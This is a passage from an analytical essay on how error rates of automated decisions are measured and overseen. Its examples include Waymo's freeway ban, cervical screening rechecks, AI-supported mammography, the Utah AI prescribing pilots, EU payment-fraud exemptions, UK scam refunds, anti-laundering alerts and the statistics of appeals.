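Waymo did the analysis itself, and an independent comparison would also have to match the types of road, the hours and the weather. But small mismatches alone could not easily explain a gap this large. The evidence on deaths is more limited. Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they do no worse than people, so 270 million miles would fall just short even if nobody had died.

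An injury rate also leaves out a stalled taxi that delays a fire engine, or a car that drives through a building site without hitting anyone. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101. *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (Campbell, 2026) reports that, in a separate incident, a car tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt.

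The department called Waymo's repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard to public safety. It had restricted the company after similar incidents in May, but the problem came back despite Waymo's corrective steps. The new restriction will stay until Waymo shows that its corrections work. The company also stopped freeway rides elsewhere in the country. Until then, it had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

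Waymo's cars run the same software, so three of them entering the same closure suggests that others would do the same at a similar one. Three human drivers who did this would probably have made separate mistakes or followed one another. The shared software gave the regulator reason to act before anyone was hurt, even though there were very few incidents compared with the miles driven. The regulator limited the ban to the roads where the problem occurred, so Waymo's cars could keep driving on city streets, where most of the evidence for their safety comes from.

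Carscoops reported at the end of November that Waymo had issued two safety recalls on the same day, one of which had no fix yet. Unlike retraining one careless human driver, a successful software correction can improve thousands of cars. But repairs need testing too, as the return of the construction-zone problem after May shows.

### Services with billions of cheap uses

The table compares how much human time each arrangement provides, assuming a 2.5-hour flight and including the time Waymo's helpers spend waiting for requests.

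| Arrangement | Staff | Human time per use |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner | Two pilots on each flight | 5 hours |
| Waymo, February 2026 | 70 helpers for 400,000 rides a week | 106 seconds |
| Example service | 55 reviewers for 1 billion uses a day | 0.0016 seconds |

If the example service employed all the world's airline pilots for as many hours as they fly, each use would get about two seconds of their time. Matching Waymo's 106 seconds would take about 3.7 million people working eight-hour shifts. Even Waymo's level of oversight, which is lighter than an airliner's, is therefore far too expensive for a service whose uses are worth a few cents each.

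Remote help could still work for a small share of uses. If the software sent one use in 100,000 to a person, 50 reviewers could handle the 10,000 cases a day. The operator would need to know that the software asks for help when it should, which it could test by planting failures. It would also need a plan for a day when requests triple, including a safe temporary decision for cases still waiting for a reviewer.

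Aviation's engineering methods are easier to copy than its staffing because their cost does not rise with every use. An operator can require that no single fault, such as a bad update, can cause a disaster, and that the limit that stops the service does not depend on the software being stopped. It can also test backups on a schedule so that a broken one does not go unnoticed for months.

Dividing a safety target among types of failure is harder. If the example service had 100 known types of failure, limiting each to one in 100 million uses would keep the total within one in a million. Aircraft makers can list the ways a control system may fail, though they can never be certain the list is complete. A chatbot that accepts any request in any wording can fail in ways nobody has thought to list, as OpenAI discovered with sycophancy.

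One advantage of high volume is that an operator can tell sooner than an airline whether a repair worked. If a repair halves the example service's failures from 1,000 a day to 500, a complete count would show the drop within a day, whereas an airline might wait years for comparable evidence. But a complete count is difficult to get because the operator has to find each failure before anyone can investigate it. An airliner crash is obvious, and investigators can start work the same day.

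## Medical screening, diagnosis and prescribing

When a screening programme misses a cancer, the patient gets a normal result, and it may be years before anyone discovers the mistake. The programme therefore has to search for such failures, usually by having a second person examine the same slide or scan.

### Rechecking cervical smears

To screen for cervical cancer, a laboratory worker examines cells from the patient's cervix under a microscope. If the worker sees nothing abnormal, the laboratory can usually report a negative result without a second examination. A US federal regulation, 42 CFR 493.1274, requires laboratories to re-examine at least 10% of these negative cases.

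If the laboratory picks them at random, the recheck finds few of the missed cases. Suppose a laboratory examines 100,000 smears, 1,000 of them contain abnormal cells, and its screeners miss 10% of those. About 99,100 slides are then labelled negative, and 100 of these labels are wrong. A random tenth of the negative slides contains about 10 of the 100 missed cases. If the second screener recognises 80% of them, the recheck finds eight. In general,

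share of missed cases found = share of missed cases in the recheck × second screener's catch rate

With a random 10% recheck, even a perfect second screener would find only a tenth of the missed cases on average. A real one may do worse than the first screener did, because abnormal slides made up 1% of the original pile but only 0.1% of the negative pile, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. The remaining abnormal slides are also ones the first screener missed.

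The laboratory can find more of the missed cases by choosing slides from patients at higher risk. Suppose these patients account for 10% of the negative slides but 40 of the 100 missed cases.

| How the laboratory chooses its 10% | Missed cases in the recheck | Missed cases found |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 10 | 8 |
| Half from high-risk patients, half from the rest | 23 | 19 |
| All from high-risk patients | 40 | 32 |

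A laboratory that rechecked only slides from high-risk patients would not know how many cases it was missing among everyone else. As a compromise, the Wadsworth Center (2016), New York State's public health laboratory, proposed requiring that the 10% of slides rechecked include both random slides and slides from patients at increased risk.

Supervisors also use the rechecks to judge individual screeners, which is difficult with so few missed cases. A screener who examines 80 slides a day gets through about 10,000 in six months. At the rates above, this screener misses about 10 abnormal slides, and a random recheck includes one of them on average. The supervisor has a 45% chance of finding no mistakes. For a screener who misses twice as many, the chance is still 20%. Federal rules require supervisors to reassess each screener's workload at least every six months, but a clean result over that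 period is weak evidence of skill.

The same rules forbid anyone to examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours. Within that maximum, supervisors must set each screener's limit based on performance. The Wadsworth Center (2026) has proposed a stricter maximum of 80 cervical and other gynaecological slides over at least eight hours, which allows six minutes a slide.

Imaging systems have raised the limit on how many slides a screener may examine in a day. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* reports that the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, allowed up to 200 slides a day with one system and 170 with another. At 200 slides in eight hours, a screener has 2.4 minutes for each. With some of these systems, the screener examines only part of the slide, so even a careful screener may miss an abnormal cell elsewhere on it.

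### Breast screening with fewer second readings

In traditional Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). If they disagree, they can discuss the case before deciding whether to call the woman back for more tests. The second radiologist may catch something the first missed, but double reading takes twice as much work from specialists who are in short supply.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could identify which mammograms needed a second reading. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) published its results on cancers that appeared after a normal screening result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. According to HealthDay (2026), the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to double reading without AI.

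According to Lund University, software in the AI group gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read the scans with the highest scores. The trial removed the second human reading from the lower-risk scans, so only one radiologist read each of those.

Earlier results from the trial showed that this cut readings by 44%. If double reading means two readings per scan, then about 88% of scans had only one reader.

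| | Double reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | About 110,000 | About 61,000 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Cancers that appeared later, before the next screening | 93 | 82 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Healthy women wrongly called back | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with far fewer readings, finding one cancer per 180 readings instead of one per 420. epocrates reports that the difference in the share found at screening was statistically significant (p = 0.031). If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

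That share can be misleading, however, because it rises whenever radiologists find more cancers, even if some would never have caused symptoms. The groups were nearly equal in size and chosen at random, so they should have contained about the same number of cancers. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer in the period that followed. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing and would have been found at the next screening anyway. Finding those early could still help, but it could also lead to treatment that some women did not need.

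Cancers that appear between screenings are a better test of whether a programme misses dangerous tumours. In this trial, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI (82 cases) and 1.76 without (93 cases). ecancer describes this as a 12% reduction, but chance could easily produce a gap that small, and the results are compatible with anything from about 35% fewer such cancers to about 19% more. The trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported reading was not much worse than double reading. It did not establish that AI reduces these later cancers, although ecancer also reports that the AI group had fewer aggressive and advanced ones.

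Radiologists in the AI group could see the software's marks, so automation bias could have affected them. The trial compared whole procedures, so its results already include any such effect. But a programme whose radiologists rely more heavily on the software after years of using it might get different results.

### Scans that no radiologist reads

A programme could go further and let software clear the lowest-risk scans without a radiologist. MASAI cannot show how safe this would be, because at least one radiologist read every scan. The trial saved a lot of work by removing second readings, which is a smaller step than removing the only reading by a radiologist.

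Suppose software clears 50,000 low-risk scans, and radiologists would have found one cancer in every 5,000 of them. Clearing the scans without a human reading would save 50,000 readings and miss 10 cancers. If radiologists would also have wrongly called back 0.5% of the healthy women, skipping the readings would spare about 250 women an unnecessary and frightening appointment.

Whether it is worthwhile to take radiologists off the lowest-risk scans depends partly on what they would do instead. In MASAI's AI group, radiologists found about 280 cancers in 50,000 readings. A programme with a long waiting list might therefore find many more cancers by moving radiologists from those scans to women it has not yet screened. A programme with enough radiologists would gain much less.

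The rate of one cancer in 5,000 is also hard to measure. To estimate it to within about 10%, the programme would need results for about 500,000 cleared scans. If no radiologist read them, the programme would have to wait for missed cancers to appear, and the supplier might update the software in the meantime.

Having radiologists read scans can also reveal a fault in the software. If a new X-ray machine made the risk scores unreliable, radiologists would start finding more cancers in scans the software had scored as low-risk. A programme that stopped having radiologists read those scans would need to send them a random sample to detect such faults.

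### Drug warnings that doctors override

In mammography, software determines how many people should read a scan, but in prescribing it often interrupts a doctor who is already making the decision. Hospital software warns doctors when, for example, a new drug could interact badly with one the patient already takes. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such warnings.

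Overriding a warning is often the right decision. The doctor may have chosen a drug combination deliberately and arranged blood tests to make it safe. Suppose doctors place a million orders, of which 100 are dangerous. The software flags 95 of the dangerous orders and 5% of the others, which gives about 50,000 warnings, of which about 0.2% concern dangerous orders. A doctor with perfect judgement would override the other 99.8%, so a high override rate does not prove carelessness.

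But a careless doctor would produce a similar figure. If doctors overrode 90% of the warnings without reading them, about 86 of the 95 flagged dangerous orders would go through. To tell careful doctors from careless ones, a hospital has to look at how often they override warnings about dangerous orders. It could have pharmacists review a sample of overridden warnings, with more drawn from the most dangerous drug combinations.

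Removing weak warnings can help even if a few real ones are lost too. Suppose the hospital switches off nine-tenths of the false warnings and loses five real ones. Doctors now see about 5,000 false warnings and 90 real ones. They would stop as many dangerous orders as before if they heeded about 11% of the real warnings, up from 10%. If seeing fewer false warnings led them to heed half of the real ones, they would stop 45 dangerous orders instead of nine or ten.

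For a few drug combinations that are almost never appropriate, the hospital could block the order until a pharmacist approves it. If this rule stopped 20 dangerous orders and 200 acceptable ones in every million, pharmacists would have only 220 to review, and one in 11 would be dangerous. Pharmacists would also be less likely than the doctor to dismiss the warning out of habit. Emergencies would need an exception, because waiting for a pharmacist could do more harm than the drugs.

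### Two prescribing pilots in Utah

In two Utah pilots, software makes the prescribing decision itself, and doctors check it less as its record grows. Doctronic's pilot covers renewals, and Nolla Health's covers new acne prescriptions. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes the stages of Nolla's pilot, and *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) sets out the stages of Doctronic's.

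| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Renewal of any of 192 drugs | First prescriptions and refills for acne, excluding severe cases and oral drugs |
| Doctor approves each prescription beforehand | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | A stage covering 500 patients, with daily reviews |
| Later checks | 5–10% of renewals each month | A sample each week |

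Accounts of the renewal pilot's first stage differ. The contract refers to 250 patients in total, while Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) and the law firm Dinsmore describe 250 renewals or requests in each group of drugs. The contract lists nine groups, so the second version would require 2,250 prior reviews. The state can amend the plan in writing, and an amendment may explain the difference.

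The difference matters because 250 patients spread over 192 drugs is an average of 1.3 patients per drug. The list includes vitamins, blood thinners and a drug for irregular heartbeats. Even 250 correct vitamin renewals would be little evidence of how safely the software renews a blood thinner.

Nolla's software has a narrower task. It uses photographs of the face and answers in a fixed format, and can choose only from treatments approved in advance. A wrong acne cream will also usually do less harm than a wrong heart drug, which makes a shorter period of prior review easier to defend.

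By the rule of three, however, a run without failures at any of these stages would leave room for a fairly high failure rate.

| Patients without a failure | Failure rate ruled out with 95% confidence | Chance of such a run if 1 in 1,000 prescriptions is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Above 3% | 90% |
| 250 | Above 1.2% | 78% |
| 500 | Above 0.6% | 61% |
| 1,250 | Above 0.24% | 29% |

If Nolla's software had a failure rate of 0.6% and treated 100,000 people, it would give about 600 of them a bad prescription. The limits also assume that doctors recognise every failure. If they recognised only 70%, a run of 100 patients with no recognised failures would rule out only rates above about 4.2%, and a run of 500 would rule out only rates above about 0.85%.

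Nolla's software is unlikely to get through 100 patients without a failure if every disagreement with a doctor counts as one. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations in earlier cases. At 96% agreement, 100 patients would produce about four disagreements. The reviewers therefore have to decide which disagreements indicate a danger and which reflect ordinary differences between doctors.

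### What the renewal results measured

In the first five months of Doctronic's pilot, the software recommended prescription renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor. The agreement rate was 91% by the first reviewing doctor's judgment, but rose to 97% after a second doctor accepted most of the renewals that the first had questioned, according to Fierce Healthcare.

For the 97% figure, a second doctor reviewed a case only when the first had doubts about the renewal, so the second opinion could only raise the agreement rate. If the company had also sent a sample of approved renewals to a second doctor, that doctor would probably have objected to some of them. The single-reviewer figure of 91% may be too low, since doctors also disagree with each other, but 97% is too high as a measure of how often two doctors would both be satisfied.

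For every 1,000 requests, these percentages mean that the first doctor questioned about 65 recommended renewals, and that neither doctor accepted about 22. Doctors also considered the software too cautious in 31% of the cases it sent them, or about 87 per 1,000 requests. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the state welcomed this caution in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that it could adjust the software to approve more requests. That would save doctors' time but could let through more unsuitable renewals.

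Nonalgorithmic reports later figures, for January to September 2026, citing data published by the Utah broadcaster KUER. Patients made 2,317 requests, and the software completed fewer than 600. Among the renewals that doctors reviewed, 13 raised safety concerns and both doctors disagreed with the software. That is about 2.2% if the doctors reviewed 600 renewals, and about 0.6% if they reviewed all 2,317 requests. Even the lower rate is more than 5,000 times the failure rate of the example service.

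A doctor can raise a safety concern without a patient having been harmed, and Doctronic says there were no adverse events. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the disagreements so far carried at most "minor-to-moderate risk". But 600 completed renewals without an adverse event would rule out only rates above 0.5%, and only if somebody would have noticed and reported one. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's figures for Utah.

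Another weakness of the reviews is that doctors judged each renewal from the information the software had gathered. When the first doctor questioned a renewal, they asked for more information, such as laboratory results. A patient may not know that a kidney test was abnormal, and a doctor who reads only the patient's answers will not know either. Nonalgorithmic cites researchers who found no public evidence that the software can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. The contract requires the software to check a national prescription database and ask whether patients have had the appropriate tests, but a patient can confirm having had a test without knowing the result. The state could measure this problem by obtaining full medical records for a sample of patients and having doctors judge those renewals again.

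This is partly why doctors' organisations object to the pilot. The American College of Physicians argues that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to use without a doctor, and that a renewal may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the agreement only after it was made, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. In its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) defended the safeguards and promised to involve the board more.

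The later safeguards are weaker than prior review. Suppose the software eventually handles 10,000 renewals a month and 10 of them are dangerous. A random check of 5–10% would include, on average, at most one dangerous renewal a month. As with cervical smears, doctors would find more by choosing riskier cases, such as patients on blood thinners or with several other prescriptions. Pharmacists provide another check, because the contract requires Doctronic to label the software's renewals and lets pharmacists refer any of them to a doctor, but they may have little more information than the software did.

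Bringing back prior review for every renewal could also make renewals more expensive or slower. Doctronic charges $4, which would pay for 96 seconds of a doctor's time if that time costs $150 an hour, before the company's other expenses. A higher price or a longer wait would deter some patients, and people who run out of medicine for high blood pressure or diabetes can come to serious harm.

Stanford HAI's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* points out that many patients struggle to reach or afford a doctor, and that many prescriptions for chronic conditions change little. For such patients, the software's failure rate matters less than whether it does more good than the alternative, which may be no medicine. After three months, Utah had no robust evidence on benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages. To make the comparison, it would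 have to find out how many of Doctronic's patients would otherwise have gone without their medicine, and for how long.

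## Payments and fraud control

Card payment systems depend on customers to find many of the software's mistakes. The software decides within seconds whether to approve a payment, and a cardholder who later sees an unfamiliar charge on a bank statement can report it the same day. A patient, by contrast, may never find out that software renewed the wrong medicine.

In 2024, people made about 111 billion payments with cards from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). About 17 million of them, or one in 6,500, were fraudulent, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the EU's banking regulator (EBA) and the euro area's central bank (ECB). That rate is about 150 times the failure rate of the example service, so there are many more mistakes to find.

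### From payment to refund

Suppose a thief uses stolen card details to buy headphones online for €76, the average value of a fraudulent card payment.

1. The shop's payment company sends a request to the bank that issued the card. Software compares the payment with the cardholder's usual behaviour and with known fraud patterns, and gives it a risk score.
2. Depending on the score, the software approves the payment, refuses it or asks for an extra identity check, such as a fingerprint in the bank's app.
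3. If the software approves the payment, the shop sends the headphones.
4. The cardholder notices the charge and disputes it. The bank refunds the money and may try to recover it from the shop through the card network.

A person at the bank may not look at a payment until the cardholder disputes it. Fraud costs an average of about 1.2 cents per card payment, and reviewing every payment beforehand would cost far more. If a review cost €2 and caught 70% of frauds, reviewing a €76 payment would save money only if the chance of fraud was above about 1 in 27. An extra identity check is much cheaper because the cardholder does the work, and the cardholder knows better than a bank clerk whether the payment is genuine.

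### Who pays for a mistake

Banks can tolerate this failure rate because the typical loss is small and somebody can repay it. EU rules also make a payment provider (a bank or other company that handles payments) liable for an unauthorised payment if it chose to skip the extra check. The provider gains from a faster checkout but pays for the fraud it lets through, so it has a reason to improve its software.

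Customers still bore 38% of losses from card fraud in 2024, with shares ranging from 12% in some countries to more than 87% in others. A customer who approved a payment, or was very careless, may have to bear the loss. The EBA and ECB suggest that some countries interpret "authorisation" and "gross negligence" in ways that make refunds harder to get.

Disputes are also an imperfect record of fraud. Some cardholders miss small fraudulent charges, and others dispute payments they made themselves, which the industry calls "friendly fraud". The payment company Adyen has warned that overall declines in payment crime hide a shift towards such hard-to-spot abuse by consumers (Adams, 2026, *Adyen scanned $1.6 trillion for fraud. Here's what it found*).

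### Current fraud rates

| Type of payment, 2024 | Fraud as a share of payments | Fraud as a share of value |
|---|---|---|
| All card payments | 0.015% | 0.033% |
| Card payments in person | 0.003% | 0.007% |
| Remote card payments, such as online purchases | 0.068% | 0.091% |
| Bank transfers | 0.002% | 0.001% |

Payment fraud in the area rose by 17% in 2024 to €4.2 billion, but remained about 0.002% of the value of all payments. National figures suggest fraud has kept growing in some countries. The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026) reports that losses in Ireland rose by more than a quarter in 2025.

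The extra check seems to reduce card fraud. Within the area, card payments without the check had about twice the fraud rate of those with it. Card payments to recipients outside the area, where the check may not be compulsory, had 17 times the fraud rate of domestic payments. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the check, because the payments also differ in other ways.

### Skipping the check while fraud stays low

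*Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, part of the EU's technical rules for payments, lets a provider skip the extra check on a remote payment if its software rates the payment as low-risk and the provider's fraud rate is low enough. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) sets the limits.

| Largest payment that may skip the check | Highest fraud rate for cards | Highest fraud rate for transfers |
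|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A provider with the average fraud rate for remote card payments, 0.091%, could therefore skip the check on payments up to €100 but not on larger ones. The limits get stricter as the possible loss grows. If fraud were equally common at every amount, a provider at the limit for each amount would expect to lose 13 cents on a €100 payment, 15 cents on a €250 payment and 5 cents on a €500 payment.

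The rule permits automation based on a measured failure rate, so regulators do not need to understand the provider's software. A provider that lets fraud rise above a limit loses the right to skip the check on payments of that size. This works because providers handle enough payments to measure the rate. At a fraud rate of 0.01%, a million card payments include about 100 frauds, enough to estimate the rate to within about 10%. The estimate is less precise in practice, because the law measures fraud by value and a few large frauds can shift the result. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires providers that use the exemptions to record their fraud data at least quarterly.

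However, a low overall fraud rate can hide a high rate among payments that skip the extra check. According to Better Regulation's *Article 19 Calculation of fraud rates*, the rate covers both payments that had the check and those that skipped it. Suppose a provider skips the check on a fifth of its payments by value, and 0.3% of that value is fraudulent, compared with 0.05% of the rest. Its overall rate is 0.1%, so it may continue to skip the check on payments up to €100, even though the fraud rate is six times as high when it does so. EBA has also confirmed that only the provider that wants to use the exemption has to meet the limit, so the other company involved in a payment may have a higher fraud rate.

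Across the area, remote card payments that skipped the check under this rule had a fraud rate of 0.08–0.09% in 2024, close to the average for all remote card payments. The software may be poor at picking safe payments, or the extra check may stop so much fraud among the riskier payments that their fraud rate falls to a similar level. A provider could find out by comparing how often criminals attempt fraud in each group, including failed attempts.

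The EU has since agreed on a new payments regulation, and Freshfields' *PSD3/PSR* (2026) reports that the final text came out on 23 April 2026. Zammit and Savona, of the law firm WH Partners, write that it keeps the exemption for low-risk payments and tasks the EBA with updating the technical rules. The percentages could change. But according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, most of the regulation will apply only 21 months after it enters into force, which means 2028 at the earliest. Until then, providers continue to use the existing exemption.

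### Good payments refused

The EU limits apply to the fraud that a provider lets through, but not to the honest payments it refuses. A provider can therefore get below a limit by refusing more payments, including honest ones.

Suppose 2,000 of every million attempted online card payments are fraudulent. The software refuses 1,320 of them, along with 0.2% of the honest payments, or about 2,000. The 680 frauds that get through match the EU's fraud rate for remote payments. A stricter setting might halve the missed frauds to 340 but refuse 1% of honest payments, or about 10,000. At €76 per fraud, it would prevent about €26,000 more fraud, but it would also refuse about 8,000 more honest payments, worth about €287,000 at the average card payment of €36. If the shops would have earned a 10% profit on those sales and the customers do not try again, the shops lose about €29,000.

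By this estimate, the stricter setting costs slightly more than it saves. A bank may choose it anyway, because the bank avoids the fraud losses while the shops lose the sales. Liability rules that cover only fraud give the bank no reason to count those lost sales. When a payment looks suspicious, asking the customer for the extra check usually does less harm than refusing the payment, since an honest customer can pass the check and complete the purchase.

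Mistaken refusals are also harder to measure than fraud. The customer knows at once that the bank has made a mistake but may just use another card, so the bank never learns that the payment was honest. The bank could measure these mistakes by approving a small random sample of the payments it would normally refuse and counting how many the cardholders dispute. In the example with the looser setting, about 40% of refused payments are fraudulent, so a test of 1,000 payments would cost about €30,000 in fraud. A large bank can afford that, but a hospital could not run such a test with dangerous prescriptions.

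### Transfers that victims make themselves

The extra identity check protects customers much less against a fraudster who pretends to be the bank than against one who pretends to be the customer. A fraudster might phone someone, warn that their savings are at risk and persuade them to move the money to a "safe" account. The victim passes the check because the account holder really is making the payment. The fraudster can then move the money on before the victim realises what has happened.

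Manipulation of this kind accounted for 74% of the value of fraudulent bank transfers in 2024, up from 65% a year earlier. The average fraudulent transfer was €2,155, 28 times the average card fraud, and customers bore about 85% of the losses.

Human review makes more sense here. On the same assumptions as before, a €2 review would pay for itself if the chance of fraud was above about 1 in 750, instead of 1 in 27. But reviewers may catch fewer than the assumed 70% of frauds, because a victim who trusts the fraudster may insist the payment is genuine.

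Since October 2024, UK banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims of such scams, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. The sending firm may deduct up to £100, and may refuse a refund if the customer took too little care, unless the customer was vulnerable. Receiving firms previously had little financial reason to stop fraudsters from using their accounts, even though they may be able to see large sums entering a new account and leaving immediately.

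Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's payments regulator commissioned, compared scams in the first year of the rule with those in 2023.

| | 2023 | First year of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scam losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Share of losses refunded | 54% | 65% |

After allowing for seasonal changes, the evaluation found that the value of scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The rule covered every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. Part of the evaluation's evidence is that the firms with the worst records improved most. The five that had received the most scam money, relative to their size, cut their rates by 52–94%, compared with at most 23% for the five that had received the least. The new incentive should produce this pattern, but firms with unusually bad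 figures in one period often improve in the next without any new rule. Many of the firms interviewed said the rule had led them to strengthen their controls, which makes the case more convincing.

Firms spent an extra £44–56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17–29 million. This calculation excludes refunds because they move a loss from the victim to the firms. But some fraudsters may have switched to payments the rule does not cover. Losses from international payment scams rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If the rule caused all of that increase, and scams not yet reported fell as much as the others, the net result would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. The rule has clearly moved losses away from victims, but how much fraud it has prevented is less certain.

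The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports a higher refund rate than the evaluation, 88% over the first 18 months. That rate counts only claims that qualify for a refund, about 301,500 of 438,300. The evaluation's 65% also includes most losses outside the rule, such as payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, so it better reflects what victims as a whole get back.

The regulator has seen no sign that refunds have made people less cautious, and firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care. But only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the refund rule, so its first year is a weak test of how people will behave once they expect a refund.

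Customers also take much longer to notice these scams than card fraud. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, according to evidence cited by Frontier Economics, and only about half of all scam victims seek a refund. A limit based on recent reports could therefore let a firm keep weak controls for more than a year. Even a full refund does not undo all the harm, since 85% of victims in the survey described long-term effects.

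The EU's new regulation takes a similar approach to the UK's. PwC Legal's *EU's new payments framework* (2026) describes compulsory monitoring by both the payer's and the recipient's providers, and a right to a refund for impersonation fraud.

### Money-laundering alerts

Banks also have to look for customers who launder money, but they cannot rely on customer reports to find the cases they miss. A launderer will not report a successful transfer, and the victims of the original crime may have no connection with the bank.

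Because few customers launder money, most alerts will be false even if the software is good. Suppose a bank has 10 million customers, 1,000 of whom launder money, and its software flags 90% of the launderers and 0.5% of everyone else. That produces 900 correct alerts and about 50,000 false ones. Analysts then review every alert, and the bank closes the accounts they judge to be laundering. If they recognise 70% of the flagged launderers and clear 98% of the flagged innocent customers, the bank closes 630 launderers' accounts and about 1,000 innocent customers' accounts. About 61% of the closures are mistakes, even though the analysts cleared nearly every innocent customer they reviewed.

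Closing an account can do much more harm than refusing a card payment. The customer may be unable to receive wages or pay rent, and could lose a tenancy that a later apology would not restore. Liability is also a poor safeguard against wrongful closures. A bank risks a large fine if it misses a launderer but may lose only a small profit if it closes an innocent customer's account, so it has a reason to close doubtful accounts.

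An appeal may not correct the mistake either. Many countries forbid a bank to tell customers that it has reported them to the authorities, so a customer may not know which payment to explain. The bank may never learn whether its suspicion was right, so it is hard to measure how often it is wrong. A fraud-rate limit like the EU's would be impossible to apply without that information.

A second review before the bank closes an account would be worthwhile even if a mistaken closure did fairly little harm. If the review cost €100 and prevented half of the mistaken closures without leaving any launderer's account open, it would be worth the money if a mistaken closure did more than about €330 of harm. The second analyst would add little without new evidence, such as an employment contract or the sale documents for a house. While collecting that evidence, the bank could limit large outgoing transfers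 and still let the customer receive wages and pay ordinary bills.

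## Content moderation, benefits and insurance claims

Social networks, benefit offices and health insurers make millions of decisions about people, and they rely on those people to object when a decision is wrong. Objecting is harder than disputing a strange charge on a bank statement. Someone who loses an account, a benefit or a treatment has to persuade the organisation that it made a mistake, sometimes without knowing what the mistake was.

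### Appeals as a detector

An appeal corrects an error only if the affected person notices the decision, manages to object, and reaches a reviewer who recognises the mistake. Suppose an agency makes 1 million decisions and gets 2% of them wrong. If half of the 20,000 people wronged notice, and a tenth of those appeal, reviewers receive 1,000 appeals. If reviewers recognise 70% of the mistakes, they correct 700 decisions, and the appeal system misses the other 19,300, or 96.5% of the errors.

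The share of appeals that succeed is a poor measure of the error rate, because it depends on how many people appeal against correct decisions. In the table, the error rate is always 2%, 1,000 wronged people appeal, and reviewers judge every appeal correctly.

| People who appeal against a correct decision | Total appeals | Share of appeals upheld |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,098 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,980 | 51% |
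| 1 in 100 | 10,800 | 9% |

The number of successful appeals isn't enough to determine a system's error rate. A thousand successful appeals in a million decisions would fit an error rate of 10% if only 1% of the wronged people appealed and all of them won.

Politicians and journalists often overlook that the success rate of appeals doesn't measure how many of all decisions were wrong. A June 2026 letter from the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026), a member of the US Congress, cites a 2018 finding by federal inspectors that patients and doctors won 75% of their appeals against refusals in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public health insurance for older Americans. The letter presents this as a sign that refusals were often unfounded, but the inspectors also found that people appealed only about 1% of refusals. Successful appeals therefore show that about 0.75% of all refusals were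 wrong, and the true share could be as high as 99.75%, depending on the refusals that nobody contested. The 75% success rate is still a good reason to audit the uncontested refusals.

Successful appeals can, however, set a minimum for the error rate. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper by researchers at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set it out for posts that a platform removes:

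share of removals that were wrong ≥ (reversals / removals) × (1 − share of reversals that did not correct a real error)

A platform that removes 1 million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals has missed a target of at most 3% wrong removals, unless more than 36% of the reversals were made for reasons other than error, such as goodwill or new evidence. This holds even if the people who appeal are unrepresentative, because removals that nobody appealed could only add to the number of errors. A low number of reversals doesn't show that the platform met the target, since many wrong removals may never be appealed. To estimate the actual rate, the platform has to recheck a random sample of removals. If 2% of removals are wrong, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 200 errors and give a standard error of 0.14 percentage points.

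### What platforms report in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to give users reasons for each moderation decision and to send those reasons to a public database. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* lists 3.8 billion decisions over its latest six months, many of them about goods on online marketplaces, and classes 43% as fully automated.

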